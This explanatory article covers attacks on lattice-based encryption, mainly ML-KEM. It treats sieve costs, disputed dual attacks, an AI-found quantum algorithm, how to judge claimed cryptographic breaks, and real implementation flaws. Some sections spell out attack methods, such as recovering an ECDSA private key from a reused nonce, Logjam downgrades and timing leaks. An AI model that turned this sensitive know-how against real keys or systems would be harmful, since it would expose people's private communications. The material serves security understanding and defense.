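An attacker can turn the equations of ML-KEM-512 into a lattice with 1,025 dimensions, one for each secret number, one for each error and one extra. The secret numbers and errors together form a vector in this lattice that is about 39 long. The shortest vector in a random lattice of the same density would be about 445 long, so an attacker who found the secret vector could recognize it by its length.

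Lattice reduction starts with a set of long vectors that describe the lattice and gradually replaces them with shorter ones. The standard algorithm, BKZ, takes b neighbouring vectors at a time, finds the shortest vector in that block, puts it at the front of the block and moves to the next one. Larger blocks produce shorter vectors but take much longer.

Attackers find the shortest vector in a block by sieving. A sieve collects a huge number of fairly long lattice vectors and looks for pairs that point in nearly the same direction, because subtracting one from the other gives a shorter vector. It repeats this with the shorter vectors until it reaches the shortest. In b dimensions, it needs about 2^(0.2075b) vectors to find enough such pairs. Comparing every pair would take 2^(0.415b) steps, but sorting the vectors by direction first reduces this to about 2^(0.292b), the rule of thumb behind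 the HAWK estimates.

### Pricing ML-KEM-512

To estimate the cost of an attack, cryptographers find the smallest block size that works. The usual test comes from NewHope, an ancestor of ML-KEM published in 2016. For ML-KEM-512, it asks whether

1.22 × √b ≤ 3329^(512/1025) × δ^(2b − 1026).

The 1.22 is the typical size of the secret numbers and errors. The left side is the length of the part of the secret vector that falls in the last block. The right side is the length of the shortest vector the algorithm would otherwise expect to find there. δ measures the quality of a reduction with blocks of size b, and gets closer to 1 as b grows.

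With blocks of 300, δ is about 1.0048. The left side is then 21 and the right side 7, so the attack can't distinguish the secret vector from many others. The two sides are about equal, at close to 24.7, when b = 406 and δ is about 1.0039. The attack therefore takes about 2^(0.292 × 406) ≈ 2^119 steps.

The table gives the same calculation for all three versions of ML-KEM and shows how the results would change if somebody found a sieve that took 2^(0.25b) steps.

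| Version | Rank | Block size | Steps at 0.292b | Steps at 0.25b | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 | 406 | 2^119 | 2^102 | 17 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 624 | 2^182 | 2^156 | 26 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 | 874 | 2^255 | 2^219 | 37 |

Seventeen bits is a factor of about 136,000. A million machines, each taking a trillion steps a second, would need about 15 billion years to break ML-KEM-512 with today's best attack and about 114,000 years with the better sieve. Such an improvement would astonish cryptographers, but it would still leave ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, out of reach. The larger versions would lose more bits of security, but they start with more.

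The constant 0.292 dates from 2016. In 2021, Elena Kirshanova and Thijs Laarhoven proved that no better way of sorting vectors by direction can lower it, at least among methods of the kind now in use. Even with a perfect sorting method, an attacker would have to handle 2^84 vectors for ML-KEM-512. To get much below that, an AI would need something other than a sieve that works on pairs of vectors.

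These attacks ignore the module structure. In 2025, Léo Ducas, Lynn Engelberts and Paola de Perthuis analysed lattice reduction that works with whole polynomials instead of single numbers. For rings like ML-KEM's, this approach needs blocks about 255 dimensions larger, so using the structure this way makes the attack slower.

### The dispute over dual attacks

A dual attack looks for ways to combine the equations so that the secret cancels, rather than looking for the secret vector directly like the attack just described. In the example with a and b, an attacker can take −3 times the first equation, add twice the second and three times the third, and subtract the fourth. Both unknowns disappear from the left side, and the right side becomes a combination of the errors alone, equal to −4. If the right-hand sides had been random numbers below 3,329, the result could have been anything.

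An attacker can use this to test a guess at part of the secret. The attacker subtracts the guessed part's contribution and combines what remains in a great many ways that cancel the other unknowns. The results tend to be small if the guess is right and should look random if it is wrong.

In April 2022, MATZOV, the Israeli army's encryption unit, published a dual attack that appeared to bring all versions of Kyber, as ML-KEM was then called, below NIST's security targets. To meet its target, the smallest version must take at least as many gates (operations on single bits) to break as finding an AES-128 key, which NIST puts at 2^143. Kyber's designers had estimated 2^151 gates, give or take a factor of roughly 2^15. MATZOV's figure was below 2^140. Gate counts are higher than the step counts in the table because each step of a sieve takes many gates.

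MATZOV assumed that the scores of wrong guesses are independent. Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed in 2023 that this is false. The attack tests so many wrong guesses that some must, by chance, fit the equations better than the correct one, so no scoring method could pick out the right guess. In their experiments, wrong guesses also scored highly much more often than MATZOV's model predicted. Many cryptographers concluded that the claimed improvement did not exist.

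The criticism was correct, but later work repaired the attack. In 2024, Amaury Pouly and Yixin Shen proved that a simpler dual attack works outside the range where the assumption fails. In 2025, Kévin Carrier, Charles Meyer-Hilfiger, Shen and Jean-Pierre Tillich presented a variant that avoids the false assumption, and supported their analysis with experiments. By their estimate, the three versions of Kyber fall 3.5, 11.9 and 12.3 bits short of NIST's targets. Breaking ML-KEM-512 would therefore take about 2^139.5 gates, close to MATZOV's original claim.

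AI has not lowered this figure. CIRG, the panel that reviewed Anthropic's November papers, wrote that the company reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme.

### How much margin ML-KEM-512 has

Gate counts leave out the difficulty of storing and moving data. Kyber's designers estimated that the sieve for the smallest version needs about 2^94 bits of memory, or roughly 2.5 billion billion billion bytes, while finding an AES key needs almost none. Moving data through that much memory would take far more time and energy than the arithmetic, and NIST argued that this makes ML-KEM-512 harder to break than AES-128.

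Daniel J. Bernstein, who had co-designed a rival lattice scheme, criticized this reasoning in 2023. He argued that NIST had multiplied the effort of computation by the effort of memory access when it should have added them, because most of a sieve's gates work on data that is already nearby. NIST stood by its conclusion.

Bernstein is right that a sieve does not incur the full overhead of accessing distant memory for every gate, so the size of NIST's allowance is open to doubt. That doubt does not put ML-KEM-512 in danger, because nobody can carry out 2^139 operations of any kind. But ML-KEM-512 has little margin if attacks improve again, while ML-KEM-768, the version common on the web, has more than 50 bits of extra margin.

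### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

The most important of Anthropic's four papers describes a quantum attack on module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. ML-KEM uses a ring of this kind, whose elements are polynomials with n coefficients, where n is a power of two and x^n equals −1.

A lattice built on such a ring has symmetries that an ordinary lattice lacks. With n = 4, for example, multiplying the list (3, 1, 0, −2) by x gives (2, 3, 1, 0), which has the same length. Anyone who finds one short vector can therefore get several more by repeatedly multiplying it by x.

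Quantum attacks had exploited this kind of structure before, but only at rank 1. In 2014, researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, revealed that they had abandoned their own lattice scheme, Soliloquy, after finding a quantum attack on it. Over the next few years, others extended the attack to all rank-1 lattices over these rings, though the extended attack finds only moderately short vectors. The lattices that arise from ML-KEM and ML-DSA have higher rank, which seemed to protect both schemes.

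The new algorithm goes beyond rank 1. For a lattice of rank k over a ring of degree n, CIRG gives its running time as about

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. If the rank is fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in n, like the 2013 algorithm for discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic. The paper covers some versions of LWE over rings and modules. Anthropic's model also wrote its proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean has verified.

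### Why 2^64 is the wrong answer

ML-KEM has degree 256, and 256^(log₂ 256) = 256^8 = 2^64. A large computing cluster can perform 2^64 operations, so the formula seems to imply that a quantum computer could easily break ML-KEM.

The formula can't support that conclusion. It describes only how the running time grows and omits constant factors in the exponent, so the logarithms could equally be natural instead of base-2, which would give 2^44. It also doesn't specify the effect of the rank. If poly(k) were k^4, for instance, k = 2 would multiply the exponent by 16 and give 2^1024.

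The true figure is of that order or higher. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, it found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) also reports Cloudflare's estimate that the attack needs at least billions of logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer.

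The next table shows how an attack can be better in theory but useless in practice. The rank stays at 2 while the degree doubles at each step. The figures for ordinary attacks start at 2^119, and we assume that the exponent doubles with the degree. For the quantum attack, we assume, purely for illustration, that the exponent is 16 × (log₂ n)².

| Degree | Ordinary lattice attack | Illustrative quantum attack |
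|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^119 | 2^1024 |
| 512 | 2^237 | 2^1296 |
| 1,024 | 2^474 | 2^1600 |
| 2,048 | 2^948 | 2^1936 |
| 4,096 | 2^1897 | 2^2304 |
| 8,192 | 2^3794 | 2^2704 |

The quantum attack outperforms the other attack at degree 8,192, but neither could ever finish at that size. The real crossover is probably at a much higher degree, since CIRG's estimate is far above 2^1000.

The attack scales well as the degree grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank and leaving the degree at 256. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank.

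Falcon, which NIST is standardising as FN-DSA, instead gains security by raising the degree, from 512 in its smaller version to 1,024 in its larger one. An improved attack might therefore erode the larger version's advantage first. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, includes FN-DSA among the standards whose strength cryptographers should reassess, but adds that degrees of 256 to 1,024 are much too small for the attack to help.

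### A quantum route that falls short

Other researchers have been working towards quantum attacks on LWE in general, including the unstructured kind. Regev showed in 2002 that a quantum computer can turn lattice problems of this type into the dihedral coset problem. In that problem, the solver receives quantum states, each combining a random number x with x + s, and must find the secret s, which is the same in every state.

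*A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) solves a version of this in quasi-polynomial time for moduli that are powers of two. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (Gupte, 2026) extends the result to any modulus whose prime factors are all small. GPT-5.6 Sol found the second paper's main algorithm in July 2026 in a conversation with Gupte.

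Neither result breaks LWE, because the algorithms need a quasi-polynomial number of states and the conversion from LWE produces only a polynomial number. ML-KEM has a second protection, since its modulus, 3,329, is prime and not small. The limit on states is the more worrying obstacle, because a small number of states contains enough information to determine s, so there is no information-theoretic barrier to recovering it. A method that could extract s efficiently from a polynomial number of states would threaten both structured and unstructured lattices.

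### The papers on unstructured lattices

Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, according to CIRG. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on those lattices. The panel considers the two findings together meaningful evidence that mainstream schemes based on unstructured lattices can resist quantum computers.

The theoretical case for unstructured lattices began in 2005, when Regev proved that LWE is hard on average, as encryption requires, if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. His proof shows that anyone with a method for solving random LWE instances could use it and a quantum computer to solve even the hardest instances of those lattice problems. This conversion is so inefficient that the proof guarantees almost nothing about the security of a particular key size, so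 designers choose key sizes based on the computing resources that known attacks would need.

A similar theorem for module lattices remains true, but it assumes that worst-case problems on module lattices are hard for quantum computers, and Anthropic's algorithm undermines that assumption for some of them as the degree grows. The corresponding assumption for unstructured lattices still stands.

Unstructured lattices are less convenient to use. FrodoKEM, the best-known scheme of this kind, has a public key of 15,632 bytes, compared with 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM at the same security level.

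### Attacks on ordinary computers that are slightly better than exponential

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also led to attacks on structured lattices. CIRG mentions such attacks and says they are separate from Anthropic's results. In November, Smart had ChatGPT derive one of these attacks (*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, 2026).

The attack expresses the LWE equations as a network of true-or-false conditions and applies the new algorithm for counting solutions. The network must be kept small because the algorithm takes about 2^(N/√log N) steps for a network with N connections, a saving of only a factor of √log N in the exponent. The usual fast method of multiplying two polynomials of degree n takes about n log n operations, and a network of that size would cancel the saving. The derivation therefore replaces the usual log n stages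 of that calculation with two, which keeps the network's size proportional to n. It also replaces the modulus with a smaller one, just large enough to leave the errors recognisable.

The basic version assumes that every secret number is 0 or 1 and that the modulus is a power of two. Later parts extend it to other cases under further conditions. According to the note, it is not possible to give a concrete point at which the new solver overtakes existing attacks, because its advantage starts only at astronomical sizes, far larger than any description of an ML-KEM key.

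A second family of attacks doesn't use the refutation. In September 2026, Hu proved in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (2026) that an ordinary computer can solve one form of unstructured LWE with small errors in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, leaving out constants. The proof did not cover ML-KEM. A month later, in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, Hu and two colleagues used help from OpenAI's models to extend the result to enlarged versions of all seven lattice schemes that reached the third round of NIST's main competition, including the ones that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

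The October attack finds the secret one number at a time. A wrong guess for a number changes the squared length of the error vector by an exact amount. The other unknown numbers add the same quantity for every guess, so they cancel out when guesses are compared. Nearly all the work goes into preparing one enormous list of random short vectors, which the attacker uses to estimate which guess gives the smallest error and then reuses for every other number in the secret.

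For the ML-KEM family, the attack takes 2^((1/2 + o(1)) × n/ln ln n) steps, where n is the total number of secret numbers and o(1) is a term that approaches zero as n grows. Leaving out that term and setting n = 512 gives 2^140, which is close to the best practical estimate. Like the 2^64 figure, however, this is not a reliable estimate, because nobody knows how large the missing term is at that size. The paper states that it establishes no loss of security for the actual standards.

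Even in the idealised formula, the exponent shrinks extremely slowly relative to n. It is 27% of n at n = 512 and would fall to half that share only when n reached about 80 million billion. The paper's contribution is a proof, whereas the usual estimates for lattice attacks depend on assumptions about how sieves and reduction behave. MATZOV's experience shows that such assumptions can fail.

### Could the quantum attack become practical?

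To threaten ML-KEM-512, the quantum attack would first have to outperform the ordinary attacks. Even if it started at only 2^1000, its exponent would have to fall by more than 860. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but leaves open whether any of them will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real threat.

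The best argument on the other side is how quickly the 2013 attacks on discrete logarithms in small characteristic improved. But those researchers were breaking real instances from the start, and their improvements made a fast method faster. The lattice attack starts out slower, by hundreds of bits, than other methods that are already too slow to be practical.

A smaller change could matter more than the 860 bits suggest, though, because most of the computation comes from constants and the dependence on the rank, and researchers haven't had long to study either. An algorithm that took n^(log₂ n) steps, whatever the rank, would break ML-KEM-1024 as easily as ML-KEM-512, since both have degree 256. Nobody has shown whether such an algorithm exists.

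Experts disagree more about how much confidence in structured lattices should fall. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written before Anthropic released the paper, Aaronson argued that these problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers and expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. He had asked in 2022 why designers would "dance on the ledge" to save some space in their keys. Ryan considers the foundations of the standards still solid and advises users to change nothing for now. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) also treats the result as no danger to current connections. Anthropic takes a position in between. It has less long-term confidence in the two standards but still believes they are among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

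Much of this disagreement is about how long secrets must last. A message that has to stay secret until 2030 is as safe as it was before November, because the attack needs a machine that doesn't exist and a running time that no machine could manage. The safety of secrets that must last for 40 years depends on mathematics discovered over the next 40 years, and for those secrets Aaronson has the better argument. Before the paper, a defender of structured lattices could say that nobody had found a way to use the structure against lattices of rank 2 or more, even in theory. AI removed that defence, and in the same year it broke HAWK using a different symmetry of the same kind of ring.

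## How to judge a claimed break

Public claims to have broken a major cryptographic problem have a poor record, even when well-known researchers make them. Some of the methods failed, and others worked only on numbers small enough to factor with a calculator.

### Schnorr's factoring method

In March 2021, Claus Schnorr, a German cryptographer known for the Schnorr signature scheme, posted a paper on factoring. The abstract ended with the claim that the method "destroyes the RSA cryptosystem". Fast factoring methods collect equations between numbers that split into small primes, as index calculus does. Schnorr proposed finding these equations by searching for short vectors in a lattice built from the logarithms of small primes. He estimated that factoring an 800-bit number would take about 84 billion operations, which a laptop can do in about a minute. Factoring the record at the time, an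 829-bit number, had taken 2,700 core-years.

Schnorr's paper stated how large the lattices had to be, so others could test the claim without following every argument. Léo Ducas wrote a short program that built lattices of those sizes and found short vectors in them, but far too few of the vectors gave a usable equation. The method would need much larger lattices, and finding short vectors in those takes too long. Schnorr had also not published the factors of any large number.

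In December 2022, a team in China revived Schnorr's factoring method, added a quantum optimisation step, and estimated that 372 qubits could break 2,048-bit RSA. The largest number the team had factored was 48 bits long, and its estimate depended on Schnorr's earlier estimate.

### Small numbers on quantum annealers

A quantum annealer is a special-purpose machine that searches for the lowest value of a formula. To factor N, the user has it minimise (N − pq)², which reaches zero only when p and q multiply to N.

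In October 2024, news reports said that researchers at Shanghai University had used an annealer made by D-Wave to crack military-grade encryption. For RSA, they had factored a 22-bit number, which anyone can do by trying the 309 primes below 2,048. The same group also reported factoring 2,048-bit numbers, but had chosen ones whose two primes were almost equal. Such numbers can be factored by taking a square root. For example, the square root of 10,403 is just under 102, and 10,403 is 102² − 1, so its factors are 102 − 1 and 102 + 1, or 101 and 103.

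Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the largest numbers quantum annealers have legitimately factored have six or seven digits, and that the approach neither beats ordinary computers nor scales. Other quantum factoring claims have similar limits. A reader commenting on a post by Schneier (2026) pointed out that the largest number tested in one paper that March was 1,363, and that the method relied on an exponentially long calculation by an ordinary computer.

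### Chen's and Simon's lattice algorithms

In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Chen claimed it could estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a factor of about n^4.5 in n dimensions, whereas the error of earlier fast methods grew exponentially. Aaronson (2024) wrote in *That IACR preprint* that the result would not quite break the main lattice schemes but would leave them vulnerable to further progress. The lattice for ML-KEM-512 has 1,025 dimensions, so n^4.5 is about 35 trillion, but the secret vector is only about 11 times shorter than the vectors an attacker would otherwise expect to find.

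Nobody could test the algorithm by running it, because it needed a large quantum computer. It had nine steps and used unfamiliar tools, and the experts Aaronson consulted in the first week were not ready to judge it. About 400 people joined an online group to work through the paper. On 18 April, eight days after Chen posted it, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim. A similar claim by Lior Eldar and Peter Shor in 2016 had lasted about a day before Oded Regev found the mistake.

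Chen's attempt was still useful. Schneier argued in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that it exposed how little research anyone had done on quantum attacks on lattices, compared with decades of work on non-quantum attacks.

In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm had inspired Shor's method for factoring on a quantum computer, posted a draft that claimed to solve the dihedral coset problem in polynomial time. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts that several of the proofs were only sketches and that readers soon found gaps in two of them. Simon tried to repair the analysis, but by 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm itself cannot work. After its third step, the algorithm uses only about the top third of each piece of measured data, which is too little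 to determine even one bit of the secret. They released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. Simon responded with a note and a revised draft in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

Schnorr, Shor and Simon all have well-known methods named after them. A strong reputation is a good reason to read a paper carefully, but these cases suggest it is little reason to believe a claim before others have checked it.

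### The RSA rumours of November 2026

From October 2026, anonymous posts claimed that an AI lab could break RSA. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that the labs were holding back major codebreaking results, but much less confident about what they were. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a web page that tracked the rumour, quotes both statements. As people repeated the story, it became a claim about factoring.

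Six AI-generated papers from Google Research probably contributed to the rumor that AI has cracked RSA. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the papers give a proof of the number field sieve's running time that doesn't rely on unproved assumptions. The sieve is an existing factoring method, and the proof doesn't make it any faster.

Two days after the first post, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had specific information about a theoretical advance that posed no imminent danger to any system in use. He had also heard rumours of dangerous breaks, but had no details. The story kept spreading after this correction. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that, by 30 November, Elon Musk had said he was hearing the rumour too, and Germany's federal information security office was examining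 a claim that somebody had broken 2,048-bit RSA.

That evening, Anthropic published its four papers, which are about lattices, not RSA. The title of the main paper was already public. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, had posted a hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Although nobody can reverse a good hash function, anyone can test a guess by hashing it, and Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched.

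The rumour was wrong about what Anthropic was about to publish, but the labs did have more serious findings. Mowshowitz writes that the weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic have since acknowledged were separate from the lattice papers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI companies had privately warned the US government before the NSA issued its advisory. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, so at least one of the findings may concern elliptic curves. By 5 December, nobody had published a faster factoring method or the factors of a properly generated 2,048-bit key.

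On 29 November, America 2.0 rated the evidence for an RSA break as low. That was a fair reading of the public record, but the record would not include a break that its discoverers kept secret.

### Questions to ask, strongest first

**Does the code recover a fresh key?** The tester makes a new key pair, gives the claimant the public key and asks for a signature on a message the tester chooses. For factoring, RSA Laboratories published challenge numbers, including one of 2,048 bits, and destroyed the factors. Anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. The tester has to choose the target because a claimant could pick an easy one, as the Shanghai group did.

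A claim that fails this test may still be true. Aaronson compares asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. There may be little visible progress until the machine works, and then progress could be fast.

**Is it the full scheme?** Anthropic's attack on HAWK passed the fresh-key test, but only for a challenge size not meant for real use. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) mentions that AI agents supervised by Google DeepMind researchers found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems. A headline could shorten that to "AI breaks RSA", but most websites use keys of at least 2,048 bits.

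**At what size does the method become faster than existing ones?** A growth rate alone is not enough to tell, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. Readers also have to know what n stands for. After Simon's draft appeared, some commentators put 768 into its formula and presented the result as the work needed to attack ML-KEM-768, but the draft's n is not the 768 in that name. The draft's algorithm needed at least n^13 samples, which is 10^26 even when n is 100. A useful estimate starts from the real parameters, as CIRG's did for Anthropic's quantum attack.

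**Does the attack need a quantum computer?** If so, it cannot threaten a live connection until somebody builds a large enough machine, although an attacker may be able to record traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

**Does the theorem match the headline?** A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from a formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Consider these two sentences:

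- For every number N, there is a program that prints N's factors within a second.
- There is a program that, for every number N, prints N's factors within a second.

The statement "for every number, there is a program that factors it quickly" is true for numbers of any practical size, but useless, because the program can contain the factors. "There is a program that factors every number quickly" would break RSA if it were true, even if limited to 2,048-bit numbers. A formal version of the second statement that put the words in the wrong order could pass the checker and prove nothing about security. Martin reported that, for its lattice papers, Anthropic had AI models compare the formal statements with the text.

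This question comes last because a theorem's headline can be accurate even when the theorem affects no key in use. Anthropic's lattice theorem is an example.

### Why checking has become the bottleneck

Testing a claimed key takes a fraction of a second, even if finding it took months, and the tester doesn't need to understand how the attacker found it. To verify a theoretical speed-up, by contrast, such as from 2^99 operations to 2^89, a reader has to check every step and every estimate, because nobody can run either attack and time it.

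Matthew Green argued on Cryptography Engineering in July 2026 that checking results is now the bottleneck in AI cryptanalysis. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but much better at producing results that only look real. He made an exception for attacks like the one on HAWK, which anyone can check by running the code. Formal proofs help with the rest, but he noted that human experts often still have to check how the theorem is stated.

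Two researchers spent nearly a month checking Claude's attack on seven-round AES. If a lab's models produced ten such attacks a month, checking them at that rate would take about twenty people working full-time. False claims take up the same experts' time. The work on Simon's draft, for example, involved Daniel J. Bernstein and Elena Kirshanova, among others.

Errors in estimates can also take longer to find than errors in proofs. Readers found the flaw in Chen's algorithm in eight days, but nobody refuted the false assumption behind MATZOV's dual attack until the following year. A quick refutation is therefore most likely when an attack is easy to run or the claim is precise enough to disprove.

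### Proof without disclosure

Some researchers want to prove that an attack exists without telling attackers how it works. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google found a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic curves with about a tenth of the resources. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that colleagues questioned whether publishing it was wise. In March 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had such a method, instead of the method itself.

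The secret was a quantum circuit, a list of operations that adds two points on a curve. Google wrote a public program that simulates such a circuit on 9,024 inputs, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and the Toffoli gates, which are especially demanding to run on real hardware. The proof shows that Google ran this program on some circuit and that the circuit passed. The program derives the test inputs from the circuit's hash, so the claimant can't simply choose inputs that a faulty circuit would get right. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would have about a 4 in 10^40 chance of passing.

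The proof is only as good as the checking program. In April, the security company Trail of Bits forged a better one, as it describes in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). It exploited two bugs:

1. The program did not check that each operation's code number was valid. A carefully chosen invalid number made it skip the line that counts Toffoli gates but still carry out the gate.
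2. The program let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output. This made it possible to erase a qubit, which the reversible gates of a real quantum circuit cannot do, and so to build the circuit from ordinary logic.

The forged circuit used nearly six million Toffoli gates, but the proof listed zero. The proof also listed 1,164 qubits, compared with 1,175 for the smaller of Google's two circuits. Google's original verification code accepted the forgery, and nobody could have distinguished it from a real advance by examining the proof. Google has fixed the bugs, and its own result is still valid.

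The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the Google team's earlier papers, worked out the main ideas and published circuits that need similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney now favours open publication. He argues that announcing a solution without publishing it attracts people to the problem, reveals that a solution exists, and reveals to criminals or governments whom to coerce.

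A zero-knowledge proof is most useful for an attack that nobody can yet run. Someone who could already factor large numbers could prove it without revealing the method, just by publishing the factors of the 2,048-bit challenge number.

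## Flaws in protocols and software as the easier target

Attackers have seldom needed to break a primitive, because the software around it is usually easier to attack. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) examined 312 vulnerabilities that a US government database listed for eight cryptographic libraries between 2010 and 2020. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, made up 37.2% of them, while 27.2% were cryptographic issues. The median vulnerability was exploitable for 4.18 years before a fix came out. All eight libraries are written mainly in C or C++, which leave memory checks to the programmer, so libraries written in newer languages would probably have fewer memory errors.

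Applications also misuse libraries that work correctly. Blessing and colleagues cite an earlier study of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities. Only 17% were in the libraries' own code, and most of the rest were in programs that used a library badly.

### Logjam

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of cryptography sold abroad, so TLS gained a deliberately weak "export" mode. Many servers still supported it twenty years later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed how an attacker who controls the network could force a modern browser and server to use export-strength keys. They called the attack Logjam.

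The browser offers its usual strong options, and the attacker replaces them with a request for export-grade key exchange. The server replies with a 512-bit prime, and the attacker edits the reply to look like an ordinary one. As Cloudflare explains, the server signs the prime but not the choice of cipher. The signature is therefore still valid, and the browser accepts the small prime as the server's choice.

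The attacker still has to solve a discrete logarithm, but most of the number field sieve's computation depends only on the prime and can be done before the attacker sees any particular connection. After a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers could solve the logarithm for each new connection in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, that week of computation put connections to 7% of the million most popular websites at risk. The current version of TLS prevents the attack because the server's signature also covers the browser's original offer.

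### ROCA

A strong algorithm also fails if its keys are predictable. A code library from the chipmaker Infineon saved time in generating RSA keys by choosing primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes, and only k and a are random. This form guarantees that p has no small factors, so the device finds a prime sooner. It also leaves far fewer possible primes. If M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, or 210, powers of 65537 would leave only 12 different remainders, whereas ordinary large primes leave 48.

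Researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia and their colleagues revealed the flaw, known as ROCA, in 2017. They used a method by Don Coppersmith that recovers a prime factor from its remainder modulo a number about half as long as the prime. For a 2,048-bit key, the attacker tries only about 2^34 remainders, which takes at most about 140 years on one processor core, or under two months on a thousand. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

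### A random value used twice

The signature scheme ECDSA needs a new secret random number, k, for every signature. A signer with private key d who wants to sign a message with hash h computes the point kG, takes a number r from its first coordinate, and publishes r together with

s = (h + rd) / k.

All the arithmetic uses remainders modulo the number of points in the group. One signature gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, k and d. If the signer uses the same k for a second message, r is also the same, and the attacker has two equations:

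s₁k = h₁ + rd

s₂k = h₂ + rd

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the private key d and gives k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂). The attacker then substitutes k into the first equation to get d = (s₁k − h₁)/r.

For example, suppose r is 7, the hashes are 10 and 40, and the two values of s are 30 and 36. Then k = (10 − 40)/(30 − 36) = 5, and the private key is (30 × 5 − 10)/7 = 20. The attack works on any curve, however strong. In December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow announced that Sony had used the same k every time it signed PlayStation 3 software, so they could calculate Sony's private key.

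Even slight predictability in k, the secret number generated for each signature, can expose the private key. In 2024, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that when the remote-login program PuTTY used one 521-bit curve, the first nine bits of k were always zero. About 60 signatures reveal 540 bits, slightly more than the key contains, and lattice reduction can then recover the key. EdDSA calculates k from the message and a secret, so signing needs no fresh randomness.

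### Heartbleed

TLS has an optional "heartbeat", in which one side sends a short message along with its length, and the other returns the message to show that the connection is still alive. OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library, didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and private keys. When this bug, Heartbleed, became public in 2014, it affected up to 66% of websites, according to Blessing and colleagues.

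### Timing leaks in early ML-KEM code

To decrypt a message, ML-KEM software checks whether each number in a secret list is closer to zero or to half of 3,329. The early reference code did this by dividing by 3,329, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the number being divided. Daniel J. Bernstein and colleagues showed that an attacker could send altered ciphertexts, time the responses and recover the private key. The attacks, called KyberSlash, took from a few minutes to a few hours on two common small processors. Programmers fixed the leak by replacing the division with a multiplication and a shift, which take the same time for every number.

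A timing leak may not be visible in the source code. In 2024, Antoon Purnal of the company PQShield found that the compiler Clang could turn carefully written ML-KEM code into a program whose timing depended on a secret bit.

### Why sound parts fail together

None of these five failures required a better attack on the primitive at its recommended strength. A security proof covers a model of what the attacker can see and do, and real systems depart from that model. The security games for ML-KEM give the attacker ciphertexts and decryptions but no timing measurements. Analyses of ECDSA assume a new, uniformly random k for each signature, and analyses of RSA assume random primes.

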